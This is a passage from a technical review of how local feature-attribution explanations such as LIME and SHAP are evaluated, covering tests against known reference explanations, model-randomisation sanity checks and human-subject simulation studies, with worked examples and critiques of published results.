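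Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of scores is not by itself a definite claim about the model and that each metric turns it into a different claim, so they do not treat these conflicts as measurement errors. They recommend choosing the metric based on how people will use the explanation. Their example is credit in the United States, where a lender who rejects an applicant must give the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, the lender can look for factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average, which makes that average a natural baseline.

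Even there, the interpretation leaves some choices open, such as whether to compare an applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who scored at or just above the passing mark. An applicant whose savings lie between the two averages falls short by one standard but not the other.

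## Tests against explanations known in advance

An evaluator can choose data or a model for which the correct importance scores are known before running any explanation method, instead of altering inputs. The evaluator then measures how close each explanation comes to these scores, which most papers call the ground truth. Some take the scores from the formula that generated the data, and others from a model simple enough to read.

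### Scores from the formula behind the data

SENECA-RC, which Riccardo Guidotti introduced in 2021, generates data from a formula and calculates the reference scores from the same formula. Akhavan Rahnama describes the procedure:

1. Choose a formula for the labels. It is a polynomial whose terms may include functions such as sine and cosine.
2. Generate a dataset from the formula and train a model on it.
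3. For the instance to be explained, find the nearest point on the model's decision boundary.
4. Calculate the derivative of the formula with respect to each feature at that point. These derivatives are the reference scores.

For the formula 2·x1 − x2, the derivatives are 2 and −1 everywhere, so every instance gets the same reference. A curved formula gives different references in different places, but they can be ambiguous. Suppose the label is 1 when x2 − x1² is positive, and the model has learned this boundary exactly. The instance (0, 1) has two nearest boundary points, (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5). The reference is (−1.41, 1) at the first and (1.41, 1) at the second, so the sign of x1's score depends on which point the algorithm finds. The derivative at the instance itself is (0, 1), which gives x1 no importance.

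Jianbo Chen and colleagues, who developed L2X, used four artificial datasets in 2018. Each has ten features, most of them drawn from a standard normal distribution. The probability that the label is 1 is proportional to:

- exp(x1 · x2) in the XOR dataset
- exp(x1² + x2² + x3² + x4² − 4) in the "orange skin" dataset
- exp(−100 · sin(2·x1) + 2·|x2| + x3 + exp(−x4)) in the nonlinear additive dataset
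- one of the last two formulas in the switch dataset, where x1 comes from a normal distribution centred on either 3 or −3. In the first case x2 to x5 determine the label through the orange-skin formula, and in the second x6 to x9 do so through the nonlinear additive formula.

A good explanation should rank the features in the formula above the others. In the first three datasets, the reference is the same for every instance, which Akhavan Rahnama considers a limitation. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 0.1, for example, the product x1 · x2 changes twenty times as fast with x2 as with x1, yet both features have the same importance in the reference. In the switch dataset, the reference varies between instances, but Akhavan Rahnama objects that the two normal distributions overlap around zero, where features x2 to x9 might all count as important. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, though,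 only about one instance in 740 falls on the wrong side of zero, so the overlap hardly affects an average over the dataset.

### A trained model may not follow the formula

The more serious objection is that these references describe the data, and a model trained on the data may not have learned the formula. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022), which presents a software framework for comparing explanation methods, gives an example with four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model may therefore predict the labels accurately from C and D. An explanation that correctly names C and D then gets a bad score because the reference lists A and B.

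They designed their own dataset to prevent this. By default it has 20 features and ten clusters of points. The centre of each cluster is 6 on one feature and 0 on the rest, and within a cluster the features vary independently. Each cluster has its own weights, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and its own mask, which selects each feature with 25% probability. Only the selected features affect the labels in that cluster, so the mask is the reference explanation for every instance in it.

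Agarwal and colleagues offer a proof that the most accurate model on such data must use the features in the reference explanation. They argue that if a model relied on other features, one that used the right features would be more accurate. Elsewhere they extend the conclusion to any accurate model.

The proof fails because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the predicted probability falls. A model could lower its probability from 0.9 to 0.8 whenever some unselected feature is negative, without changing any predicted label or its accuracy. A faithful explanation of its probabilities would still have to give that feature some credit.

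The proof also assumes that the features are independent across the whole dataset, but they are independent only within each cluster. If x1 is near 6, the instance belongs to the first cluster, so x2 is probably near 0. An accurate model has to use this information to identify the cluster before it can apply the right weights. The feature x1 then works like x3 in the switch function, but the mask for the first cluster leaves it out three times in four. Akhavan Rahnama shows such a case in a neural network trained on four clusters. The reference gave one feature no importance in a cluster whose nearest decision boundary depended on it.

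An evaluator can avoid the objection by explaining the formula directly, without training a model. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) did this with about 2,000 randomly generated formulas in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* They also classify Guidotti's method as a test on known models, not on known data. Using SENECA-RC's formula as the model removes the risk of faulty training, but the ambiguity at the boundary remains.

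### Weights, or weights times values

Evaluators who want to use real data can train a model that is easy to read, such as a logistic regression. This model predicts the log odds of a class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class:

log odds = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …

Agarwal and colleagues use the weights w as the reference for every instance. In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) object that the weights are a global explanation. They use the terms w1·x1, w2·x2 and so on as the reference instead, and call them Model-Intrinsic Additive Scores. They also have the explanation methods explain the log odds rather than the probability, so that the explanation and the reference describe the same quantity.

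The two references can disagree about the most important feature. Take the weights (2, −1), an intercept of zero and the instance (0.1, 3).

| Reference | x1 | x2 | Most important feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | −1 | x1 |
| Weights times values | 0.2 | −3 | x2 |

The log odds are −2.8, a probability of about 6%. Almost all of this comes from the term for x2, but a one-unit change in x1 would have twice the effect of the same change in x2. The terms and the weights are both correct references, but the terms measure how much each feature contributes to this prediction's log odds, while the weights measure how much the log odds would change if a feature changed. The weights are a valid local reference even though they are the same for every instance, because in a linear model a one-unit change has the same effect everywhere.

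The choice of reference largely determines which methods score well. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit (the HELOC dataset) and compared each explanation's ranking of the features with the ranking given by the model's weights. The gradient had a rank correlation of 1.0, LIME 0.994, SHAP 0.384 and random scores 0.005. The gradient's perfect score was guaranteed, because the gradient of a logistic regression's probability is the weights all multiplied by the same factor, p(1 − p). Integrated Gradients also scored 1.0, but in a version that omits the usual multiplication by each feature's distance from the baseline. SHAP scored low because it measures contributions rather than weights.

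In the same table, the gradient has a sign agreement of only 0.469, compared with 0.929 for LIME. The gradient's signs must either all match those of the weights or all be reversed, depending on which of the two classes it explains. LIME may therefore score higher only because the software explained different classes with the two methods.

### The baseline hidden in the reference

Multiplying the weights by the values implicitly sets the baseline to zero, so w·x measures a feature's contribution relative to zero. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives w·(x − mean), which measures the contribution relative to the feature's average.

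Suppose the features in the example above have means of 0 and 3. SHAP's scores for the instance (0.1, 3) are then 2 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.2 for x1 and −1 × (3 − 3) = 0 for x2. The log odds are −3 on average and −2.8 for this instance, and SHAP correctly attributes the whole difference of 0.2 to x1. But the reference scores are (0.2, −3), which rank x2 first, so the rank correlation between the absolute scores is −1, the worst possible result for a correct explanation. If both means were zero, SHAP would match the reference exactly.

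Zero can also be an arbitrary point on the scale. Suppose ages in a dataset run from 20 to 80 with an average of 50, and the evaluator explains the prediction for someone aged 50. Standardising the data, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, turns this person's age into 0, so the reference score for age is 0. Min-max scaling instead maps 20 to 80 onto 0 to 1, so the same age becomes 0.5 and the reference score is half the weight. The model can make identical predictions in both cases, because the intercept compensates for the shift.

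Rahnama and colleagues standardised their numerical features for the main results. This sets each feature's average to zero, which brings the reference close to SHAP's. It also gives a feature at its average a score of zero, the same result that Akhavan Rahnama criticises in deletion tests.

One of their examples shows how odd a baseline of zero can be. They trained a logistic regression on the logical function AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. At the input (1, 0), their reference explanation gives 0.422 to the first feature and 0 to the second, even though AND outputs 0 there because the second input is 0. The example is also flawed because the model has not learned AND. It gives the output 1 a probability of 75% at this input.

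### Results for linear models

Rahnama and colleagues tested three explanation methods on 40 tabular datasets. They explained linear regressions on 20 of them, and logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes classifiers on the other 20. Gaussian naive Bayes describes each feature by a separate normal distribution in each class. Its log odds are also a sum with one term per feature, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the feature's probability densities in the two classes.

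The methods were LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI). LPI replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. For each test instance, Rahnama and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the absolute scores in the explanation and those in the reference. A correlation of 1 means the two rank the features in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. In a blog post about the study, Rahnama counts an average above 0.7 as faithful.

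| Explained model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP can explain linear regression, but that people should not trust them for high-stakes classification. They suggest two possible reasons for the failure: both methods fit linear regression surrogates to class probabilities, and classifiers may have more complex decision boundaries than linear regressions.

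Neither reason can explain the drop from 0.920 to 0.212 for logistic regression in this study. The methods explained the log odds, which are a linear function of the features, just like the output of a linear regression, so the two tasks are mathematically the same.

Six of the 20 classification datasets have only numerical features, and the other 14 also have categorical ones, such as a person's occupation. Averaging the published logistic regression results separately for each group gives very different figures.

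| Features in the dataset | Datasets | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only numerical | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Some categorical | 14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Almost all of the failure is in the datasets with categorical features. Rahnama and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as the number of categorical features rises. They present this as a weakness of the explanation methods, but the reference scores could equally be responsible. Rahnama and colleagues turned each categorical feature into one column per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. Every column with a 0 gets a reference score of zero, so most of the columns tie for last place.

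SHAP measures from the average instead. If a category has a weight of 2 and includes 40% of people, SHAP gives it 2 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.8 for someone outside it. This score is reasonable, because not belonging to the category does lower the log odds relative to the average person, but it disagrees with the reference. The mismatch probably explains much of the failure, though an evaluator would have to repeat the study with a reference centred on the average to confirm this. It cannot explain all of it, since SHAP reached only 0.22 on a dataset of spam emails that has no categorical features.

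The results for LPI raise another doubt. The paper's formula for LPI averages the signed changes in the output. For a linear model, this average is w·(mean − x), which is SHAP's score with the sign reversed. Since the study compares absolute values, the two methods should have tied on linear regression, yet they scored 0.920 and 0.677. The gap probably comes from how the methods were implemented. The LPI code may average absolute changes, which is how Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues define LPI in their study of LambdaMART. Either way, the gap is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that explanations whose scores add up to the output have an advantage on linear regression.

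Scaling also affected the scores. When Rahnama and colleagues replaced standardisation with min-max scaling, LIME's average for logistic regression fell from 0.258 to 0.165 and SHAP's rose from 0.212 to 0.239, so the best method changed even though the models' accuracy hardly did. Some of this may be due to the explanation methods, which also depend on the scale of the data, but the reference explanations had changed too.

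Averages also conceal large differences between instances. On census data, LIME's correlations for logistic regression ranged from the best possible value to the worst.

### Whether this solves the blame problem

Akhavan Rahnama argues that references taken from interpretable models avoid the blame problem because they come directly from the explained model, so any explanation that disagrees with them must be wrong.

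Taking the reference explanation from the model's own weights improves on synthetic data. If a logistic regression learns the wrong weights, the reference contains those wrong weights, so a faithful explanation is not marked down for the model's mistakes. Evaluators also don't have to guess what the model learned or query it on unrealistic inputs to find out.

But a correct explanation of a correct model can still get a poor score. In the example with means of 0 and 3, the score is the worst possible because the explanation and the reference measure contributions from different baselines. Evaluators can blame the explanation only after they have checked that it and the reference measure the same thing. In the 40-dataset study, the two probably measure different things for most of the categorical columns.

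### Additive models with curves and interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer adjust for these differences before comparing. They consider a model's raw coefficients an inappropriate standard for judging LIME and SHAP. Because LIME's coefficients apply to standardised data, they convert the coefficients back to the original scale and multiply them by the feature values. For SHAP, they add the average of each feature's true contribution to that feature's score. In the earlier example, this turns (0.2, 0) into (0.2, −3), which matches the reference exactly.

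The test also covers additive models that are not linear. Such a model is a sum of terms, each of which may be a curve and may involve more than one feature. If a term combines x1 and x2, the reference explanation has no separate score for either, so the test compares the term with the sum of the explanation's scores for x1 and x2. The test groups terms that share a feature and compares only the totals for each group.

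They trained two kinds of additive model, one made of smooth curves and the other of small neural networks, on three datasets. Both kinds had the same terms. For images of digits, they used a convolutional network with an additive structure. The table gives the cosine distance between each explanation and its reference. A distance of 0 means that their scores are in the same proportions. MAPLE fits a linear model to training rows selected by a random forest.

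| Dataset | Type of model | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Small networks | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Curves | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Small networks | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| HELOC (credit) | Curves | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| HELOC (credit) | Small networks | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
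| MNIST (digits) | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

SHAP scores almost perfectly here, although its rank correlation on the same credit data was only 0.384 in OpenXAI. The models differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that SHAP is compared with a different reference.

SHAP's success is also partly guaranteed. In an additive model, exact SHAP scores for a group of features that does not interact with the rest add up to the group's output minus its average, so the totals must match the group's output once Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back. The remaining errors show how well the program estimated the scores, but they are not independent evidence that SHAP divides credit correctly.

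Comparing totals can miss a wrong explanation, as the switch function shows. Written as a sum, the function is x1·x3 + x2 − x2·x3. The terms overlap, so all three features end up in one group, and the test compares only the total with the output. An explanation that gave all the credit to x2 at (1, 0, 1) would pass. Carmichael and Scheirer anticipated this problem and report a separate measure of how well the explanation's features match the model's terms. On MNIST, where each term combines two pixels, this measure was 0.5 for every method.

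The correction for SHAP can also hide errors, because it adds part of the reference to the explanation. In the earlier example, an explanation that gave both features zero would become (0, −3), and its cosine distance from the reference, (0.2, −3), would be only 0.002. Subtracting the averages from the reference instead would be a stricter way to put the explanation and the reference on the same baseline.

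On the randomly generated formulas, which had between 2 and 1,024 features, every method got worse as the number of features and interactions grew, but SHAP remained the best. LIME explained 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. LIME seemed to improve with more features only because it had failed to produce any explanation for many of the harder formulas.

Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether methods give better explanations when their scores add up to a good prediction of the model's output. The rank correlation between the quality of this prediction and the quality of the explanations ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across the models. These figures are rough because each is based on at most five methods, but they are consistent with the earlier evidence that fidelity does not guarantee correct scores.

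### Ranking models and tree ensembles

In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues extended the approach to models that rank search results. Their model adds up the outputs of small neural networks, one for each feature, and these outputs serve as the reference. They trained it on data from the Yahoo search engine, reduced from 700 features to 100, and explained the documents it ranked second and tenth in 20 searches. No version of LIME was the most faithful in all cases, and the results depended on the document's rank and the number of samples LIME used.

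Two models of this kind can behave identically and still have different "correct" explanations. Adding 5 to the output of one small network and subtracting 5 from another leaves every ranking score unchanged but changes two of the reference scores by 5. Centring each network's output on its average would solve this.

A reference is harder to define for tree ensembles. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues count how often each feature appears on the paths a document takes through LambdaMART's trees, but these counts don't measure how much each feature contributes to the output. For example, the two-level tree for the switch function uses x3 and x1 at (1, 1, 1), so both get a count of one, although flipping x3 there doesn't change the output.

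Their study used five other measures, and no method was faithful on all measures and all three datasets. Methods designed for ranking did best on infidelity, while general methods such as LIME, SHAP and LPI usually did better on the path counts and on two deletion measures. Random scores came first on a measure called fidelity on two datasets, possibly because the paper defines this measure as a squared error but treats larger values as better.

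*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Local Feature Attribution Explanations* (Rahnama, 2025), a doctoral thesis that brings this work together, concludes that local explanations are faithful for linear regression but not for logistic regression, naive Bayes or neural ranking models. It finds SHAP and LPI faithful for random forests and gradient boosting, using tests that alter the input and need no reference explanation. It also concludes that general explanation methods consistently outperform those designed for ranking when the model is LambdaMART. "Consistently" seems too strong, because the ranking methods scored better on infidelity for every dataset in the earlier study.

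### From simple models to complex ones

A logistic regression can be explained without LIME, so these tests are useful only if their results carry over to black boxes. Rahnama and colleagues accept that a good result on a simple model does not guarantee one on a complex model, but they argue that a method which fails on simple models is very unlikely to succeed on complex ones. Carmichael and Scheirer reason the same way.

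A method that explains a linear model well may still fail on a black-box model. A linear model has the same weights everywhere, so testing on one cannot show whether a method chooses a good neighbourhood, which was the main difficulty with local surrogates. The gradient ranks the features of a logistic regression perfectly when the weights are the reference, but on a random forest it is zero almost everywhere, so it cannot rank the features.

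The argument from failure is more persuasive, but it depends on why the method failed. LIME's binning can give a feature zero weight even in a linear model, and there is no reason to expect that fault to disappear in a neural network. A failure caused by a different baseline is not evidence that the method is faulty on either kind of model.

Results on one kind of model may not predict results on a similar kind. LIME's error was about four to thirteen times larger on the models made of curves than on those made of small networks, although both had the same terms and curves are usually considered simpler. The thesis also finds SHAP unfaithful on logistic regression but faithful on tree ensembles. Because the two tests differed, this is not a clear counterexample to the idea that a method that fails on simple models will also fail on complex ones, but it does not support that idea either.

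### How the similarity measure can decide the winner

Even with the right reference, an evaluator must choose how to measure an explanation's closeness to it. In an example from Rahnama and colleagues, rank correlation, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity all favour the same explanation when calculated correctly. They report that rank correlation favours a different explanation from the other two measures, but they read the Euclidean distances as similarities and give one distance as 0.28 instead of 0.335.

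Their general point is still true. Suppose the reference is (0.50, 0.30, 0.28) and an evaluator compares explanation A, (0.50, 0.28, 0.30), with explanation B, (0.90, 0.20, 0.10).

| Measure | A | B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.45 | A |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.999 | 0.897 | A |
| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 | B |

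Explanation A is almost identical to the reference but swaps the order of two features with nearly equal scores. Explanation B has every feature in the right order but greatly exaggerates the first one's score. B is better for someone who sees only a ranked list, and A for someone who uses the scores themselves.

The choice of similarity measure changes the results on real data too. For logistic regression in the 40-dataset study, LIME had the highest average rank correlation, LPI the highest cosine similarity and SHAP the highest Euclidean similarity. But in an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), which used 20 datasets, LPI did best by rank correlation and LIME by the other two measures.

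Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation for tabular data because programs usually show users a ranked list, but they acknowledge that it can mislead when many features are unimportant. Suppose a model has 20 features, of which three matter and 17 have tiny scores. An explanation that ranks the three important features perfectly and the rest at random has an expected rank correlation of only 0.39, far below the threshold of 0.7.

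Comparing only the top K features avoids this but requires choosing K. Agarwal and colleagues instead average, over all possible values of K, the share of top K features that the explanation and the reference have in common. When K is the total number of features, every explanation agrees completely with the reference, so even a random one scores well above zero on average. On the credit data, SHAP scored 0.586 on this measure, only 0.088 more than random scores did.

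## Tests with randomised models and with human readers

Without reference scores, an evaluator can still run a weaker check of whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this for saliency maps, which are feature attributions drawn as heatmaps over images. They destroyed what a network had learned and then explained the same images again. Some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model, so a convincing appearance is poor evidence that a map depends on the model.

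1. Explain the trained network's prediction for an image.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, which produces the output, with random numbers, and explain the same class again.
3. Measure how similar the two explanations are, for example by the rank correlation of their scores.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.

Besides cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact, to find out which layers an explanation depends on. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels instead of randomising its weights. A network can memorise shuffled labels, but it then classifies new images no better than chance. If a method gives this network the same explanations as a properly trained one, the method cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

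The tested methods all use the network's gradients. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer to score regions of the image, and Guided GradCAM multiplies those scores by the scores from guided backprop.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Explanation changes | Pass |
| GradCAM | Explanation changes | Pass |
| Guided backprop | Almost none | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Almost none | Fail |
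| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs change almost at once, absolute scores stay similar | Depends on whether the evaluator keeps the signs |

The result in the last row is mixed because both methods multiply something like a gradient by the input. A pixel with the value zero therefore gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background is zero, so the outline of the digit remains visible even when the network's weights are random.

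Akhavan Rahnama writes that most of the tested methods gave similar explanations for the original and randomised networks, but the published results are more evenly divided.

### What a randomised network keeps

Akhavan Rahnama argues that the blame problem also arises in tests with randomised models. A randomised network may still contain useful structure, so an explanation that stays the same after randomisation may be correct. Akhavan Rahnama's evidence is that networks can memorise random or corrupted labels. This is relevant to the test with shuffled labels, but not to the test that replaces trained weights with random numbers.

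In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) make a better case for the same objection. When an evaluator randomises from the top down, the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If a pixel has no effect on the output of those layers, it cannot affect the layers above, so a faithful explanation must score that pixel near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of an image network and randomised the rest. The explanations of two photographs still showed the outlines of a fish and a golf ball, and still marked the lake and the grass as irrelevant.

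Strong signals from the intact layers also tend to dominate the layers that follow. Binder and colleagues' theorem covers the case where one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size. The chance that random weights let the small group outweigh a positive contribution from the large one is then at most about 3%. Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because they have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet left its scores for 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores, and the explanation rightly changed very little.

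A separate fault lies in the measure of similarity. Many of these tests use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is very low, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and this helps the gradient to pass.

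Binder and colleagues also found that guided backprop clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients when they covered the top-ranked patches of an image with a blurred copy. This conflict with the randomisation test does not by itself show which test is wrong, since covered images are unrealistic too, but the argument about noise does not depend on it. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether an explanation responds to the model, but that nobody should use it to rank methods.

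The choice of images also affects these tests, because in a photograph with one prominent object, a good explanation and a map of the edges can look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each picture contains two objects and only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backprop highlighted the relevant object for the trained network but not for a random network, so it passed the test.

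### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise is not mistaken for sensitivity. It also randomises from the bottom layer up. Averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse and barely affected guided backprop.

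Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and calculates how much more complex the explanation becomes:

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e and ê are the explanations before and after randomisation, and ξ measures an explanation's complexity as the entropy of a histogram of its scores. The entropy is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. A faithful explanation should become more complex after randomisation, because a random network's output is less certain. By this measure guided backprop ranked above the gradient, which reverses the original finding.

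The improvement in reliability is modest. Hedström and colleagues rated each test from 0 to 1 by whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. Averaged over their 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the original test scored 0.61, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. Random scores, which ought to come last, sometimes ranked above real methods. Efficient MPRT also ignores where scores occur, because it uses a histogram that records only how often each one does, so a method that assigned the right scores to the wrong pixels would get the same result as a perfect one.

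The explanations from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so every method passes if the test is a yes-or-no check. The test therefore rules out very little when used as Binder and colleagues recommend.

### Sensitive to the model but wrong about it

Passing the randomisation test shows only that the explanation depends on the model. Reversing the sign of every score in a gradient explanation makes it wrong about the direction of every effect, but it still changes as much under randomisation as the original and gets the same test result. Like tests of continuity, the randomisation test compares explanations with each other, not with the model's behaviour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats passing it as a necessary condition for an explanation method.

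Some researchers still treat passing the randomisation test as proof that an explanation is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between explanations from before and after randomising its own image model, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

The randomisation test is probably too easy for LIME and SHAP. Both use only the model's outputs, and a random network gives different outputs, so their scores will almost certainly change. LIME's scores also vary from run to run, so an evaluator would first have to measure how much they vary for the same model.

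### Readers who predict the model's output

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classify evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts perform all or part of a real task, such as diagnosing patients. In a human-grounded evaluation, people perform a simplified task and need not be experts. A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and calculates a proxy, as deletion, ROAR and randomisation tests do. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

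Akhavan Rahnama swaps two of Doshi-Velez and Kim's definitions, assigning experts to human-grounded evaluation and lay people to application-grounded evaluation. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) follows the original definitions. Its study of 104 lay people on a simulated task is human-grounded, and its study of experts diagnosing skin diseases is application-grounded.

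In forward simulation, a common human-grounded task, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. An answer counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even where the model is wrong. Many explanations make the task trivial by revealing that output. LIME's display, for example, includes the predicted probability.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) avoid the leak by explaining some instances and testing people on others. When the explanations are local, this test measures how well people can infer the model's global behaviour from them. For example, a correct explanation of the switch function at (1, 0, 1) lists x1 and x3. A reader who concludes that the model copies x1 will predict the wrong output at (0, 1, 0), even though the explanation applied only to (1, 0, 1).

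Counterfactual simulation tests something closer to what a local explanation claims. In Hase and Bansal's version, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output for an edited copy of that input.

### Two controlled studies

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again, now with explanations, and repeated the predictions.

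They compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes, the decision-boundary method lists edits that reverse the prediction, and the prototype method points to a similar known case. The composite method combines all of these. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The left and right pairs of columns divide the same answers in different ways.

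| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

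Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, those for LIME on tabular data and for the prototype method in the counterfactual test. About one in 20 would reach that threshold by chance, so even these two are uncertain. Students may also have improved because they saw the examples twice, though the small changes elsewhere suggest that practice alone did little. They rated the composite explanations among the best, but these did not clearly improve their predictions, and ratings in general did not predict how much an explanation helped.

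That study compared methods without knowing how correct their explanations were. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled correctness. They simulated both the data and the classifier, so no errors could come from a trained model. Each of 200 participants saw line graphs with a highlighted region and predicted whether the AI would answer "Class A" or "Class B". The highlighting overlapped the region that determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback.

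Participants predicted less accurately when explanations were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but accuracy fell no further at 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small gains on a faithfulness metric may therefore make no difference to readers, although one artificial task cannot establish a general threshold. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Others predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, so a good prediction score does not prove that the reader has understood the model.

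### When readers already know the task

If a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly, a reader who ignores the explanation and judges every review correctly will match the model 90% of the time. Akhavan Rahnama objects that evaluators cannot tell how much of a score comes from the reader's own knowledge, and that readers who understand the task poorly can make a good explanation look bad.

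A control condition without explanations largely accounts for readers' prior knowledge, because the evaluator can measure the difference that the explanation makes. Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so that a reader who always answers with the true label matches the model only 50% of the time. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same precaution in a study with wolves and huskies. That study adds a group who see an uninformative heatmap, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any heatmap. Baer and colleagues went further and used meaningless graphs, about which nobody has prior knowledge.

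Balancing correct and incorrect predictions may not be enough. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as cheap substitutes for human readers. On several balanced datasets, the language models matched the explained model's predictions more than 70% of the time after seeing only the task description and the class names, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of its errors. An ambiguous text can presumably mislead two models, or a model and a person, in the same way. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly.

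Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" removes this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues included a sham explanation that only named the predicted class, for instance "surgeon". It beat every real method of the same type because it revealed what the hidden label stood for, even though it gave no information about why the model had chosen that class.

Studies closer to real work can also measure whether explanations mislead people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which analysts review cases with and without explanations while researchers record their accuracy, confidence and time. If an explanation raised the analysts' confidence without improving their decisions, that would be a warning sign that it misleads them, even if they liked it.

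### Agreement with human reasons

Other evaluators skip the prediction task and compare an explanation with the reasons people give, such as the words they underline or the object they outline. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the model may have learned to do the task using a different logic from people's, in which case a faithful explanation will differ from their reasons.

For example, the failed switch model always outputs x1. At (0, 1, 0), someone who knows the switch function would name x2 and x3 as the reasons for the correct output. An explanation that names the same two features matches this person's answer, but the model uses neither. The faithful explanation names only x1, so it has no overlap with the human answer.

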